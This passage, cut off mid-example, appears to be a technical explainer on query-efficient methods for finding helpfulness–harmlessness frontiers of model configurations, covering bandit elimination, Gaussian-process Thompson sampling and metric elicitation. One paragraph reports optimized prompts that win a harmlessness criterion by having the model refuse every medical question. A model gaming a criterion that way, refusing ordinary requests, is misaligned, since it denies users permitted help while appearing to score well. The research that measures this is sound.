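Here gᵢ is the gap for configuration i in Borda scores, and Lᵢ is a logarithmic term, ln(4Kdmᵢ²/δ), where mᵢ = 1 + ⌈log₂(4/gᵢ)⌉. Leaving the logarithms aside, the number of queries grows with the number of objectives times the sum of the inverse squared gaps, so a configuration with half the gap needs four times as many queries. In the example, C adds about 6 to the sum and each of the others adds about 57. The formula gives a limit of about 455,000 queries, far more than the algorithm is likely to use.

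Shan and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. They imagine one configuration that dominates all the others by the same latent-score gap, Δ, on every objective. Raising any of the others by 2Δ on just one objective would put it on the frontier, so a reliable method has to rule out d(K − 1) possibilities. In the worst case this takes at least

d(K − 1)/Δ² × kl(1 − 2δ, δ)

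queries. The last factor measures how hard it is to tell a 1 − 2δ chance from a δ chance, and it grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). As long as the latent scores stay within a fixed range, the cost of VB-EGE depends on d, K and Δ in the same way, apart from logarithms.

No method can improve much on how the number of queries grows, but one could still need far fewer queries, because this result ignores constant factors. With two objectives, four configurations, a latent gap of 0.45 and δ at 5%, the lower bound is only about 70 queries. Constant factors matter in practice when physicians are paid by the hour.

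Choosing opponents at random wastes some queries. Showing that M is more helpful than B by comparing them directly would take about a third as many queries as estimating their Borda scores. Jamieson and colleagues proved that random opponents are close to the best choice if nothing is known about the pattern of preferences. They also constructed a case in which knowing the pattern in advance reduces the number of comparisons needed for n items from roughly n² to n log n. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a pattern, but VB-EGE does not use it when choosing opponents.

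*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) addresses the simpler problem of finding the best k items on one objective. Its method fits latent scores as comparisons come in, identifies the items inside and outside the top k that are most likely to be in the wrong order, and chooses the comparisons that best separate them. The number of comparisons it needs approaches the theoretical minimum, including constant factors, as δ approaches zero.

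Shan and colleagues adapted this method to frontiers, using several approximations to make it computable. In 26 simulated settings where every run finished, their version took nine times as many comparisons as VB-EGE, by geometric mean. It took fewer comparisons in only one setting, which had 16 models, the fewest they simulated. A cruder method, which spreads comparisons evenly and fits Bradley–Terry scores, took about half as many comparisons as VB-EGE with 16 models, roughly the same number with 32, and 4.8 times as many with 128. The case for VB-EGE is therefore weakest for expert studies, which usually compare only a handful of configurations.

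### Tests on public votes

The more realistic tests used votes from Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt and choose between answers from two unnamed models. The three datasets covered text, web search and images. The researchers kept the largest group of models in which every pair had at least one vote with a clear winner on every objective. They then ran each method 100 times, again with δ at 5%.

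| | Text | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 35 | 8 | 12 |
| Objectives | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Votes, counted once per objective | 73,135 | 4,305 | 23,458 |
| Models on the frontier | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Comparisons used by VB-EGE | 86.8 million | 124.3 million | 8.8 million |
| Cost without elimination | 16.54 times | 3.96 times | 4.59 times |
| Cost of even sampling with fitted Bradley–Terry scores | 18.27 times | 1.20 times | 1.68 times |
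| Cost of even sampling with averaged win rates | 301.36 times | 15.20 times | 28.60 times |

Every method found the expected frontier in every run. The second row from the bottom is the most useful comparison for a small study, because most researchers would fit Bradley–Terry scores anyway. With eight models, VB-EGE saved only a sixth of the comparisons.

The algorithm made no mistakes in 12,400 simulated runs, although a 5% error rate would have allowed 620. This suggests that it is too cautious. Lower thresholds generally made it stop sooner, but the proof covers only the default settings.

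VB-EGE used 124 million comparisons, which the researchers drew with replacement from the search log's 4,305 votes, so each vote was used about 29,000 times on average. They also treated the log's own frontier as the true one. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can find the frontier of a fixed table of win rates, and how much faster it is than its rivals, but not whether the table is accurate.

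For the search models, a fresh set of votes from the same users could easily produce a different frontier. Each pair of models received about 17 votes on each objective, so each Borda score is based on about 120 votes and has a standard error of roughly 0.045. The smallest gap the algorithm had to resolve was 0.0046, about a tenth of the standard error.

The results also depend on how ties are treated. The main tests excluded votes for "tie" and "both bad", which made up between 27.5% and 38.0% of the votes on these models. When the researchers counted each of these votes as half a win for both sides, a fourth model joined the text frontier. When they fitted a statistical model of ties instead, that fourth model replaced one of the original three. The search and image frontiers stayed the same under both methods. However, the number of comparisons for images rose from 8.8 million to 114.5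 million with half wins and 471.6 million with the fitted model, as the smallest gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.006 and 0.002, respectively.

This is a concern for harmlessness questions, where ties can be very common. If evaluators called half of all harmlessness queries ties, regardless of which configurations they were comparing, counting ties as half wins would halve every difference in harmlessness scores. Where those differences determine the gaps, the number of queries needed would roughly quadruple.

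The results are also hard to apply to helpfulness and harmlessness because the objectives in these tests were types of task. Users gave one overall preference, and the researchers sorted the votes by whether the prompt involved code, mathematics, creative writing and so on. A model can be the best at both code and mathematics, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. We therefore can't infer from these tests how many models would be on a frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness, or how close together they would be.

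Even within the text data, the choice of categories changed which models were on the frontier. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was on it for general prompts, code and mathematics, but all three models were on it when instruction-following replaced general prompts. Under the strict definition, adding an objective can put more models on the frontier but never removes one, which helps explain why five of the eight search models were on a frontier with nine objectives. The tests also treated all voters as a single evaluator, so the frontier reflects their combined preferences and may not match any particular user's.

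### Working to a fixed budget

Most expert studies have a fixed number of hours, and the people running them would rather know how best to use those hours than how long it would take to be certain. Kone and colleagues designed their original method for this situation. They give the example of clinical trials, which usually fix the number of patients in advance, and warn that reaching a stated level of confidence can take prohibitively long.

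In one version of their method, each round settles the configuration with the largest gap, whether or not that gap passes a threshold. The rounds are timed so that the budget runs out when one configuration is left. This version could also use comparisons, because the result of comparing a configuration with a random opponent is an unbiased measurement of its Borda score.

With 800 queries for the four configurations, C would get 63 results on each objective before being rejected, the next configuration to be accepted or rejected would get 84, and the last two would get 126 each. By a normal approximation, this would find the right frontier about 96% of the time. VB-EGE needs 38 times as many queries to guarantee 95%. Calculating the 96% requires the true scores, which a real study wouldn't know. If M were slightly worse on both objectives, 800 queries would give the wrong frontier more often,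 and the output wouldn't show that it was wrong.

Researchers have tested fixed-budget elimination mainly on objectives that a computer can measure. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it to choose among up to 100 prompts for summarizing news articles. Each trial scored a prompt on overlap with a reference summary and on brevity. With a budget of eight to ten trials per prompt, elimination recovered about 90% of the true frontier's hypervolume, which is the area of the score plot that the frontier dominates. Sampling all prompts equally recovered percentages in the low to mid 80s. Hypervolume is a forgiving measure, since choosing a prompt just short of the frontier loses little of that area.

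Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, tested how often methods found the exact frontier for accuracy and speed among 14 combinations of model and temperature (a setting that controls randomness). With the largest budgets, elimination failed to find it 0.4% of the time on mathematics problems and 14.8% on questions about everyday physics, compared with 2.6% and 27.0% for even sampling. With the smallest budgets, even sampling was competitive, because elimination sometimes acted on noisy early results. Their method also accounts for differences in the resources needed to evaluate each configuration. This helped only slightly, but those differences were small in the test. It could matter more with experts, who need longer to read some models' answers than others.

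Automatic measurement makes the problem much easier because each trial scores a configuration on all the objectives, whereas a comparison query yields only a win or loss on one objective. But near-ties are a problem in both settings. Xue and colleagues started with 108 configurations for one task and 132 for the other, and cut them to 14 because so many were tied or nearly tied. On the Arena text data, VB-EGE spent 64% of its comparisons in a final phase that usually had only two models left to settle.

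Researchers running an expert study have little reason to spend queries on that. The guarantee for VB-EGE covers every phase at once, so they can stop after any phase and report which configurations are on the frontier, off it or still unsettled, with the same 95% confidence in the first two lists. In the four-configuration example, they could stop after 8,872 queries, with C rejected, and ask evaluators to choose among A, B and M.

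## Searching a continuous range of model settings

VB-EGE chooses among configurations that already exist. Developers can often create new ones by changing a number, such as the proportion in which they mix two models, which gives too many possible settings to compare one by one. But helpfulness and harmlessness usually change gradually as the number changes, so an evaluator's answer about one setting is also evidence about nearby settings. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) introduced dueling scalarized Thompson sampling (DSTS), which uses this evidence to choose which two settings the evaluator should compare next.

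### Where the ranges come from

Methods for training a model on several objectives produce such ranges. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, trained a separate model at each of six weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They also tried training only two models, one on each objective, and averaging their parameters:

mixed model = x × (helpful model) + (1 − x) × (harmless model)

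Every mixing coefficient x between 0 and 1 gives a different model without further training. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, instead trained a single model that takes the weights as numbers at the start of its prompt. They trained it on 11 pairs of weights, and its behaviour also followed pairs outside the training set.

Testing a new training weight requires training a new model, which took Zhou and colleagues about four GPU-hours. A search that proposed two new weights in each of 100 rounds could take 800 GPU-hours, and the evaluators would have to wait for each pair of models. If the search instead varies a mixing coefficient or a weight in the prompt, the next pair is ready almost at once. But a search can only find the best trade-offs within its own range, and the models in this range may be worse. In tests with simulated feedback, Zhou and colleagues' separately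 trained models consistently offered better trade-offs than their mixtures.

Evenly spaced settings may not be enough, because equal steps in a setting need not produce equal steps in behaviour. In a toy task from He and colleagues, an agent earns separate rewards for catching fish and gathering wood. When they trained it on weighted sums of the two rewards, using nine evenly spaced weights, one reward tended to dominate the results.

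These papers also publish helpfulness–harmlessness frontiers, but without using human evaluators. Zhou and colleagues scored theirs with reward models (another name for preference models) and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, and they list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. He and colleagues used reward models and acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the training weights in a similar way and used both reward models and an LLM judge.

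Tan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of scorer can matter. These are the average scores of three of their larger models:

| Trained for | Helpfulness (judge) | Harmlessness (judge) | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Helpfulness only | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Both, with equal weights | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

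This paragraph reverses the paper's labels for the two single-objective models because the scores suggest that the paper swapped them. The model trained for both objectives dominates the harmlessness-only model on the judge's scores, but on the reward models' scores it dominates the helpfulness-only model instead. Some of the margins are tiny, but the harmlessness gap between the two single-objective models is clear on the reward models' scores (2.35) and nearly disappears on the judge's (0.24). A hospital should therefore use these methods to generate configurations and ask its own experts to compare them.

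### Gaussian processes

Bradley–Terry fitting gives each configuration its own latent score. When settings vary continuously, each objective instead has a curve f, where f(x) is the latent score at setting x. The curve is unknown, so the search uses a probability distribution over possible curves.

A Gaussian process is the usual choice. It is a distribution over curves in which the heights at any finite list of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Before any data arrive, the average curve is typically flat at zero. A covariance function determines how strongly the heights at two settings go together. A common version, for curves whose height has a variance of 1, is

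correlation between f(x) and f(x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the curve can change. If ℓ is 0.3, the heights at 0.4 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.95, while those at 0.1 and 0.9 have a correlation of only 0.03. If someone could measure the height at 0.4 exactly and found it to be 1, the estimate at 0.5 would become 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.32. At 0.9 it would become just 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.97, so the search would still know very little about that setting.

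Evaluators provide choices instead of heights. Astudillo and colleagues connect the two with the formula

P(evaluator prefers x₁ to x₂ on objective r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(fᵣ(x₁) − fᵣ(x₂)) / λᵣ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap divided by a noise parameter, λᵣ, which the software estimates from the answers. A gap of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of preferring the better setting if λᵣ is 1, and 88% if it is 0.2. If the evaluator picks the best of several outputs, the chance of picking output i is exp(fᵣ(xᵢ)/λᵣ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all outputs shown.

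After each answer, the software multiplies the probability of each possible curve by the probability of that answer under that curve. The result has no exact formula, so the software approximates it. Suppose that ℓ is 0.3, λᵣ is 1, and the first evaluator finds the mixture at 0.7 more helpful than the one at 0.3. The average helpfulness curve, which was flat before this answer, rises to 0.24 at 0.7 and falls to −0.24 at 0.3. It also rises to 0.28 at 0.8 and falls to −0.28 at 0.2, although nobody has seen outputs from those mixtures.

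This only helps if the smoothness assumption is roughly right. If a model abruptly began refusing most medical questions at some mixing coefficient, the fitted curve would smooth out the jump and give wrong estimates near it.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can be used to choose which settings to compare next. It draws one possible curve at random from the current distribution and picks the setting where that curve is highest. If 70% of the probability belongs to curves that peak at 0.6, it picks 0.6 with 70% probability. It still sometimes picks less-known settings, because some plausible curves peak there. This makes the search less likely to miss a better setting than if it always compared those that look best so far, and less likely to waste queries on poor settings than if it always compared the least-known ones.

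A comparison needs two settings, so the "dueling" version draws two curves independently and asks the expert to compare the settings where they peak. These settings tend to be far apart when much is uncertain, and they move closer together as answers accumulate. If both curves peak at the same setting, the comparison gives no information, and a practical study would draw again.

### A full round with two mixing coefficients

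DSTS extends this to several objectives by turning each pair of sampled curves into one number with randomly chosen weights. These are not the evaluator's weights. They change every round so that the search covers the whole frontier. Each round has six steps:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process for each objective to all the answers so far.
2. Draw weights at random, with every set of weights that sums to one equally likely.
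3. Draw two independent samples. Each contains one curve for every objective.
4. In each sample, find the setting with the highest combined score.
5. Show the evaluator outputs from the two settings, and ask which is better on each objective.
6. Add the answers to the data.

The combined score is the augmented Chebyshev formula:

combined score = smallest of wᵣ × fᵣ(x) + ρ × (sum of wᵣ × fᵣ(x))

Here wᵣ is the weight on objective r, and ρ is a small positive number. The ρ term breaks ties between settings with the same smallest weighted score, so the selected setting is always on the frontier.

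Suppose that a round draws weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, and that ρ is 0.05. To keep the example short, the mixing coefficient can take only six values. The two samples might look like this:

| Mixing coefficient | Sample 1: helpfulness, harmlessness | Combined | Sample 2: helpfulness, harmlessness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 1.7 | 0.135 | 0.4, 1.6 | 0.216 |
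| 0.2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.255 | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.414 |
| 0.4 | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.414 | 1.3, 0.7 | **0.467** |
| 0.6 | 1.3, 0.8 | **0.530** | 1.4, 0.5 | 0.343 |
| 0.8 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.284 | 1.5, 0.3 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 1.8, 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.5, 0.2 | 0.156 |

In sample 1, the 0.6 mixture has weighted scores of 0.52 and 0.48, so its combined score is 0.48 + 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.53, the highest in the sample. In sample 2, the combined score is highest at 0.4, so the evaluator compares how the 0.4 and 0.6 mixtures answer the parent's question about paracetamol.

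The evaluator finds the 0.6 answer more helpful and the 0.4 answer more harmless. If λ is 1 for both objectives, the probability of the evaluator's helpfulness choice was 60% under the helpfulness curve in sample 1 and 52% under the one in sample 2. The odds of the first curve relative to the second therefore rise by 14%. The same calculation for harmlessness gives 9%. One round changes the distribution only a little, but each later round starts from the updated version.

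This example uses only positive scores. When some scores are negative, the formula can't rank some frontier points first under any weights. Consider three configurations with scores of (2, −1), (1, 1) and (1.1, −0.9). None dominates another, but no choice of weights and ρ ranks the third first. Astudillo and colleagues rely on the result that every frontier point ranks first for some weights, but that result holds for shortfalls from an ideal point, and the formula as printed uses raw scores. Subtracting each sampled curve's highest value from that curve before combining the curves would fix this.

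DSTS also works when a computer can measure one of the objectives, such as the length or cost of an answer. The Gaussian process for that objective uses the measurements directly, and evaluators have one fewer question.

### Hypervolume

To compare search methods, researchers usually calculate the hypervolume of the configurations each method finds. With two objectives, each configuration defines a rectangle on the score plot, with one corner at its scores and the opposite corner at a fixed reference point below and to the left. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

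In the four-configuration example, C, at (−1, −1), can serve as the reference point. The rectangle between C and A, at (1, 0), is 2 wide and 1 high. The rectangle between C and B, at (0, 1), is 1 wide and 2 high. Each has an area of 2, and they overlap in a square with an area of 1, so the hypervolume is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

Adding M raises the hypervolume only to 3.20, even though M may be the one the hospital wants. The hypervolume also depends heavily on the reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the rectangles for A and B have no area, so M accounts for the entire hypervolume of 0.20.

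Testing more settings can raise the hypervolume but never lower it, so some published comparisons favor the method tested at more settings. On helpfulness and harmlessness, He and colleagues report a hypervolume of 10.22 for their own method, tested at 11 settings, and 9.05 for training with fixed weights, tested at only five.

### Tests with simulated evaluators

Astudillo and colleagues tested DSTS on six problems and compared it with five other ways of choosing pairs. Two problems were standard mathematical functions, and two imitated car crash tests. The others were simulations of a self-driving car and of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk. **All the evaluators were simulated, and none of the problems involved a language model.**

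The competitors were:

- Random, which picks both settings at random.
- PBO-DTS-IF, which asks one overall question and uses dueling Thompson sampling with a single Gaussian process.
- qParEGO, which combines the objectives with random weights, as DSTS does, but looks for the largest expected improvement on the best setting so far.
- qEHVI, which looks for the largest expected increase in hypervolume.
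- qMES, which looks for the most information about the best achievable scores.

The last three came from problems where a computer observes the scores, and the researchers adapted them for comparisons. Each run began with a few random pairs, twice the number of settings plus two. The method being tested then chose another 100. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times and ranked the methods by hypervolume:

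| Problem | Settings varied | Objectives | Result for DSTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 (mathematical) | 6 | 2 | First |
| DTLZ2 (mathematical) | 3 | 2 | Tied for first with qParEGO |
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 | Second to qMES |
| Car side impact | 7 | 4 | First, closely followed by qMES |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | First |
| Exoskeleton | 5 | 2 | First, closely followed by qParEGO and qMES |

On DTLZ2, random choice beat three of the more sophisticated methods. PBO-DTS-IF and qMES favoured settings that were optimal on one objective, and qEHVI kept returning to a small, mediocre region. Random choice covered the frontier reasonably well but showed the evaluator many poor settings. Letting evaluators choose from four options instead of two improved DSTS and its two strongest competitors on the six problems, though with language models evaluators would have to read twice as many answers.

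DSTS consistently did better than the method that asked one overall question. This is consistent with the argument for asking about each objective separately, but the test put the single-question method at a disadvantage. The simulated evaluator answered the overall question with new random weights every time, as if a physician's priorities changed from one pair to the next. The single-question method also received only one answer per pair, while DSTS received one for each objective the evaluator had to judge.

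For a single mixing coefficient, the same schedule would take 104 pairs, or 208 queries on two objectives. At MedArena's average pace, an expert could answer these in less than nine hours. VB-EGE needed about 30,600 queries for four configurations. The difference comes partly from sharing information between neighbouring settings and partly from giving up the guarantee of finding the exact frontier.

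The simulated evaluators were also unusually reliable. The researchers set the noise so that evaluators made mistakes 20% of the time when comparing two settings in the top 1% on an objective, and less often on easier pairs. In the four-configuration example, by contrast, evaluators comparing A and M on helpfulness choose the less helpful one 37% of the time.

The agreement rates in *Safe RLHF* also suggest that real evaluators are noisier than the simulated ones. *Safe RLHF* found that crowdworkers agreed with each other on about 68% of pairs in general when judging helpfulness and safety, which is the rate expected if two people each make independent mistakes 20% of the time. The simulated evaluators made mistakes that often only on the hardest pairs. Some of the crowdworkers' disagreement, though, may have come from different tastes instead of mistakes.

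With language models, the prompt is another source of noise. An exoskeleton setting produces much the same walk each time, but a mixture of two models may answer a question about fever well and one about a rash badly. An evaluator who sees one answer from each mixture is therefore judging the effect of the prompt as well as the setting. Using many different prompts would keep the search from optimizing for a single prompt, but it would require more queries.

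### What the convergence theorem requires

Astudillo and colleagues proved that, as the number of rounds grows without limit, DSTS learns exactly which settings are on the frontier. For each setting, the estimated probability of being on the frontier goes to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't. The theorem has three conditions:

- The number of possible settings is finite. Rounding a mixing coefficient to two decimal places would satisfy this, leaving 101 settings.
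- Each round compares two settings.
- The search follows a modified rule. It chooses the first setting as usual, but with a small fixed probability it replaces the second with a reference setting that stays the same throughout.

The search uses a reference setting because comparisons show only differences between settings. Comparing two promising settings with the same reference often enough shows how far each is above or below it on every objective, and subtracting one difference from the other gives the gap between the two settings. On three of the test problems, using a random reference setting 5% of the time made almost no difference to performance.

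The proof also assumes that the true curves come from the distribution the search started with and that evaluators' answers follow the choice formula, with independent noise on each objective. The noise would not be independent if an evaluator's first answer about a pair influenced the second.

The theorem does not indicate how many rounds are enough. Astudillo and colleagues noted that the corresponding bounds were unknown even for a single objective. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) has since analysed a Thompson sampling method after a finite number of comparisons, but only for one objective.

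Even so, convergence is a useful property, because some plausible methods lack it. Astudillo and colleagues proved that qEHVI can keep generating questions forever without identifying the best setting. Their example has one objective and four settings. Settings 1 and 2 have known scores of −1 and 0. Settings 3 and 4 are either both good, with scores of 1 and ½ in an unknown order, or both bad, with scores of −½ and −1 in an unknown order. The initial probability that they are both good is less than a third.

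Only settings 3 and 4 could improve on what is already known, so the method compares them with each other in every round. But the gap between them is ½ whether they are good or bad, so the answers show which of the two is better but not whether either beats setting 2. If the search starts with a 70% probability that setting 2 is the best, that probability never changes.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem because setting 2 is the best in 70% of its samples. At the start, 42% of its pairs would compare setting 2 with setting 3 or 4, which is the comparison needed to find the best setting. A developer could have the same problem if they tested two new mixtures against each other but never against the model already in use.

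### How many settings can vary

The search becomes harder as more settings vary at once. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out that the computing time for a Gaussian process fitted to comparisons grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. In their test on a ten-variable mathematical function, a standard method of this kind ran out of memory after 650 comparisons.

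*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to searching the whole range at once. Its methods instead look for improvements near a good setting, and they did especially well on problems with many variables. But local search is better suited to finding one good setting than to mapping a whole frontier. For one or two mixing coefficients and a few hundred queries, neither limit should matter much.

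### Searching over prompts

A prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to change, but prompts don't fall on a natural continuous scale. A program can represent each one as a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, which brings back the problem of too many variables. Performance may not vary smoothly with those numbers either, since Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) note in *PrefPO* that small changes in wording can cause large changes in performance. Methods that search for prompts by comparison therefore work differently from DSTS, and the following three all look for a single best prompt.

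*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) trains a neural network on people's choices to predict a score for each prompt in a pool. Each new pair contains the tried prompt with the highest predicted score and a second prompt, chosen partly because it differs from earlier ones. At any point, the method can recommend the tried prompt with the highest predicted score.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) also starts with a fixed pool, but an LLM judge makes the comparisons. The method uses a form of Thompson sampling to look for a prompt that beats every other prompt more than half the time or, if none exists, one that beats the most others.

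PrefPO creates new prompts during its search. An LLM judge compares the outputs from two prompts against a written criterion, without seeing the prompts, and explains its choice. Another model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. Singhal and colleagues also checked for prompts that exploit the wording of the criterion without serving its purpose. On a harmlessness criterion, for example, a prompt could win by making the model refuse every medical question. A separate LLM judge flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for this kind of exploitation, and 86% of those from TextGrad, a competing method.

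Li and colleagues' prompt search covers several objectives but relies on automatic measurements. They also consider searching for the prompt that does best on one main objective while meeting minimum standards on the others, which is a simpler target than the frontier. A hospital could use this to find the most helpful prompt whose answers are harmless enough, if it had a harmlessness rating with a defined level for failure.

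Combining prompt search with DSTS would require evaluators to answer a separate question about each objective, and the search would need a separate score model for each. Each model would also have to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions, because Thompson sampling draws from a distribution and an ordinary neural network gives only one prediction. Cercola and colleagues reduce the computation this takes by estimating uncertainty only for the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their language model example. The search would then draw new random weights for the objectives each round, as DSTS does, and return a set of prompts instead of a single best one.

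The rewriting step also needs to change, because PrefPO improves the losing prompt, and neither prompt loses overall when an evaluator finds one prompt's answer more helpful and the other's more harmless. The rewriting model could revise both prompts, using the evaluator's reasons to make the first prompt's answers more harmless and the second's more helpful.

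## Estimating how much an expert weighs each property

Even with a complete frontier, the hospital has to choose one configuration from it. If an expert's utility is a weighted sum of the scores, the weights determine which configuration is best for that expert.

Asking for the weights directly works poorly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several properties of AI responses from 0 to 100 and then rated real responses. On average they gave helpfulness 89.6 and safety 80.5. These ratings convert to weights of 0.53 and 0.47, which are too close to help much in choosing between a helpful model and a safe one. People who ranked a property highly favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour individual responses that scored higher on text-based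 measures of it.

### What one answer rules out

Comparisons measure the weights indirectly. If one configuration is more helpful and the other more harmless, their weighted sums tie at exactly one value of w, the weight on helpfulness, and the evaluator's choice shows whether their own w is above or below that value. In the four-configuration example, A and B tie at 0.5, A and M at 0.45, and B and M at 0.55. C has a lower weighted sum than the others at every value of w, so queries about C provide no information about the weights, which is another reason to find the frontier first.

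A good query cuts the remaining range of w in half. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, comparing A with B does this. If the expert prefers B, w is below 0.5. Comparing A with M next would be a poor choice, because the expert would give the same answer for 90% of the remaining range. The comparison would provide 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an even split.

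The Stanford materials recommend queries that the evaluator can answer clearly but whose answer the analyst can't predict. Even odds aren't enough to identify such a query, because two nearly identical replies also have even odds, and the evaluator would only be guessing between them.

If the expert then prefers M to A, w is below 0.45, and no further query about these four configurations can narrow the range of possible weights. B has the highest weighted sum throughout that range, so the hospital doesn't need a more precise estimate. More precise weights matter when there are many configurations to choose from, such as when a mixing coefficient can vary continuously.

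### Metric elicitation

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, worked out the search for weights in full for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups. Their example is a doctor choosing between systems that flag patients who may have cancer. The doctor's metric, the formula by which she judges such a system, is unknown but linear:

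value = m₁ × (true positives) + m₀ × (true negatives)

True positives are patients with cancer whom the system flags, and true negatives are healthy patients whom it clears, both measured as shares of all patients. The formula doesn't need separate terms for missed cancers and false alarms because the numbers of patients with and without cancer are fixed. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the doctor's preferences, so a single angle θ describes the metric, with m₁ = cos θ and m₀ = sin θ. If the doctor values both kinds of correct answer, θ is between 0° and 90°.

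Suppose a statistical model estimates each patient's probability of having cancer. The best classifier for a given metric flags everyone whose probability is at least m₀ / (m₁ + m₀). A doctor who considers a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm has weights of m₁ = 0.875 and m₀ = 0.125, so she should use a threshold of 12.5%. We can therefore find her weights by finding the threshold she prefers.

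As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the classifier goes from flagging everyone to flagging no one, and its true positives and true negatives trace a curve. This curve is the upper boundary of what any classifier can achieve with the available information. It can't bend inward, because choosing at random between two classifiers can achieve any result on the straight line between their results. Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that patients' probabilities are spread continuously, without gaps or clumps, which rules out straight stretches and corners along the curve.

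The search depends on the curve bulging outward. This shape makes the doctor's value rise steadily up to one point on the curve and fall steadily after it, so comparing points shows which way the peak lies. On a straight stretch, a doctor whose weights matched its slope would find every point equally good. A corner would be the best point for a range of weights, so her answers would not show which of those weights she has.

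The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with the range of angles from 0° to 90°.
2. Mark five evenly spaced angles, including both ends, and find the best classifier for each.
3. Ask the evaluator to compare each classifier with the next one along, which takes four queries.
4. If the favourite is at either of the two lowest angles, keep the lower half of the range. If it is at the middle angle, keep the middle half. Otherwise, keep the upper half.
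5. Repeat until the range is no wider than a chosen tolerance ε, and report its midpoint.

Each halving takes four queries, so the total grows in proportion to log(1/ε). Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on that rate. Narrowing 90° to 0.7° takes seven halvings, or 28 queries. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) presents a later version that needs at most three queries per halving, which lowers the total to at most 21.

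The guarantee assumes that the evaluator answers wrongly only when the values of two classifiers differ by less than a fixed amount. The error in the weights is then at most √2 × ε plus a term that grows with the square root of that amount. Halving this second term would require an evaluator who can reliably distinguish pairs whose values are four times as close. This assumption is more favorable than the Bradley–Terry model, under which an evaluator can be wrong about any pair.

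In simulations with a smooth boundary, the algorithm recovered all eight metrics tested to within about 0.01 on each weight. It did less well on real data, where the limited number of patients turns the smooth curve into a series of steps on which the search can get stuck. With a tolerance of 1.1°, it missed 57% of 28 metrics on a dataset of 19,020 records and 79% on one of 569. With a tolerance of 6.3°, it missed none on the larger dataset and 7% on the smaller. A frontier made up of a few language models has much coarser steps than either dataset.

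### A trial with ten people

All those evaluators were simulated. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried the method on ten people with university backgrounds, none of whom reported working in healthcare. The participants compared charts showing how two systems would classify 100 patients. The search stopped when the range of thresholds was 0.05 or narrower, which takes five halvings and so at most 15 queries.

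The participants' estimated weights on true positives ranged from 0.64 to 0.97. They all knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none of them could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier than giving a number. Hiranandani noticed that they took longer over close pairs, though the study didn't time them.

Each participant then compared 15 more pairs, chosen at random. The estimated weights predicted 91% of a participant's choices on average, with a range of 73% to 100%. This is weaker evidence for the weights than it seems, because the random pairs came from a small disc in the middle of the achievable results. In about half of them, one system was better in both respects, so any weights would have predicted the choice. For pairs drawn this way, equal weights would predict about 80% of the choices of someone whose true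 weights were 0.875 and 0.125. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison.

### The same search for helpfulness and harmlessness

Suppose mixing two language models produces a frontier shaped like a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each mixture has an angle t between 0° and 90°, a helpfulness score of cos t and a harmlessness score of sin t. The expert's weights also define an angle, whose tangent is the weight on harmlessness divided by the weight on helpfulness. A mixture's value to the expert is the weighted sum of its scores, which is proportional to the cosine of the difference between the two angles. The expert therefore prefers the mixture whose angle matches that of the weights, and value falls equally fast on either side of it.

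So an expert will prefer whichever of two mixtures is closer to that favourite. If the two mixtures are placed symmetrically about the middle of the remaining range, one answer shows which half contains the weights.

Take a physician with weights of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness, an angle of 71.6°. Each query below compares the most harmless model, at (0, 1), with another mixture:

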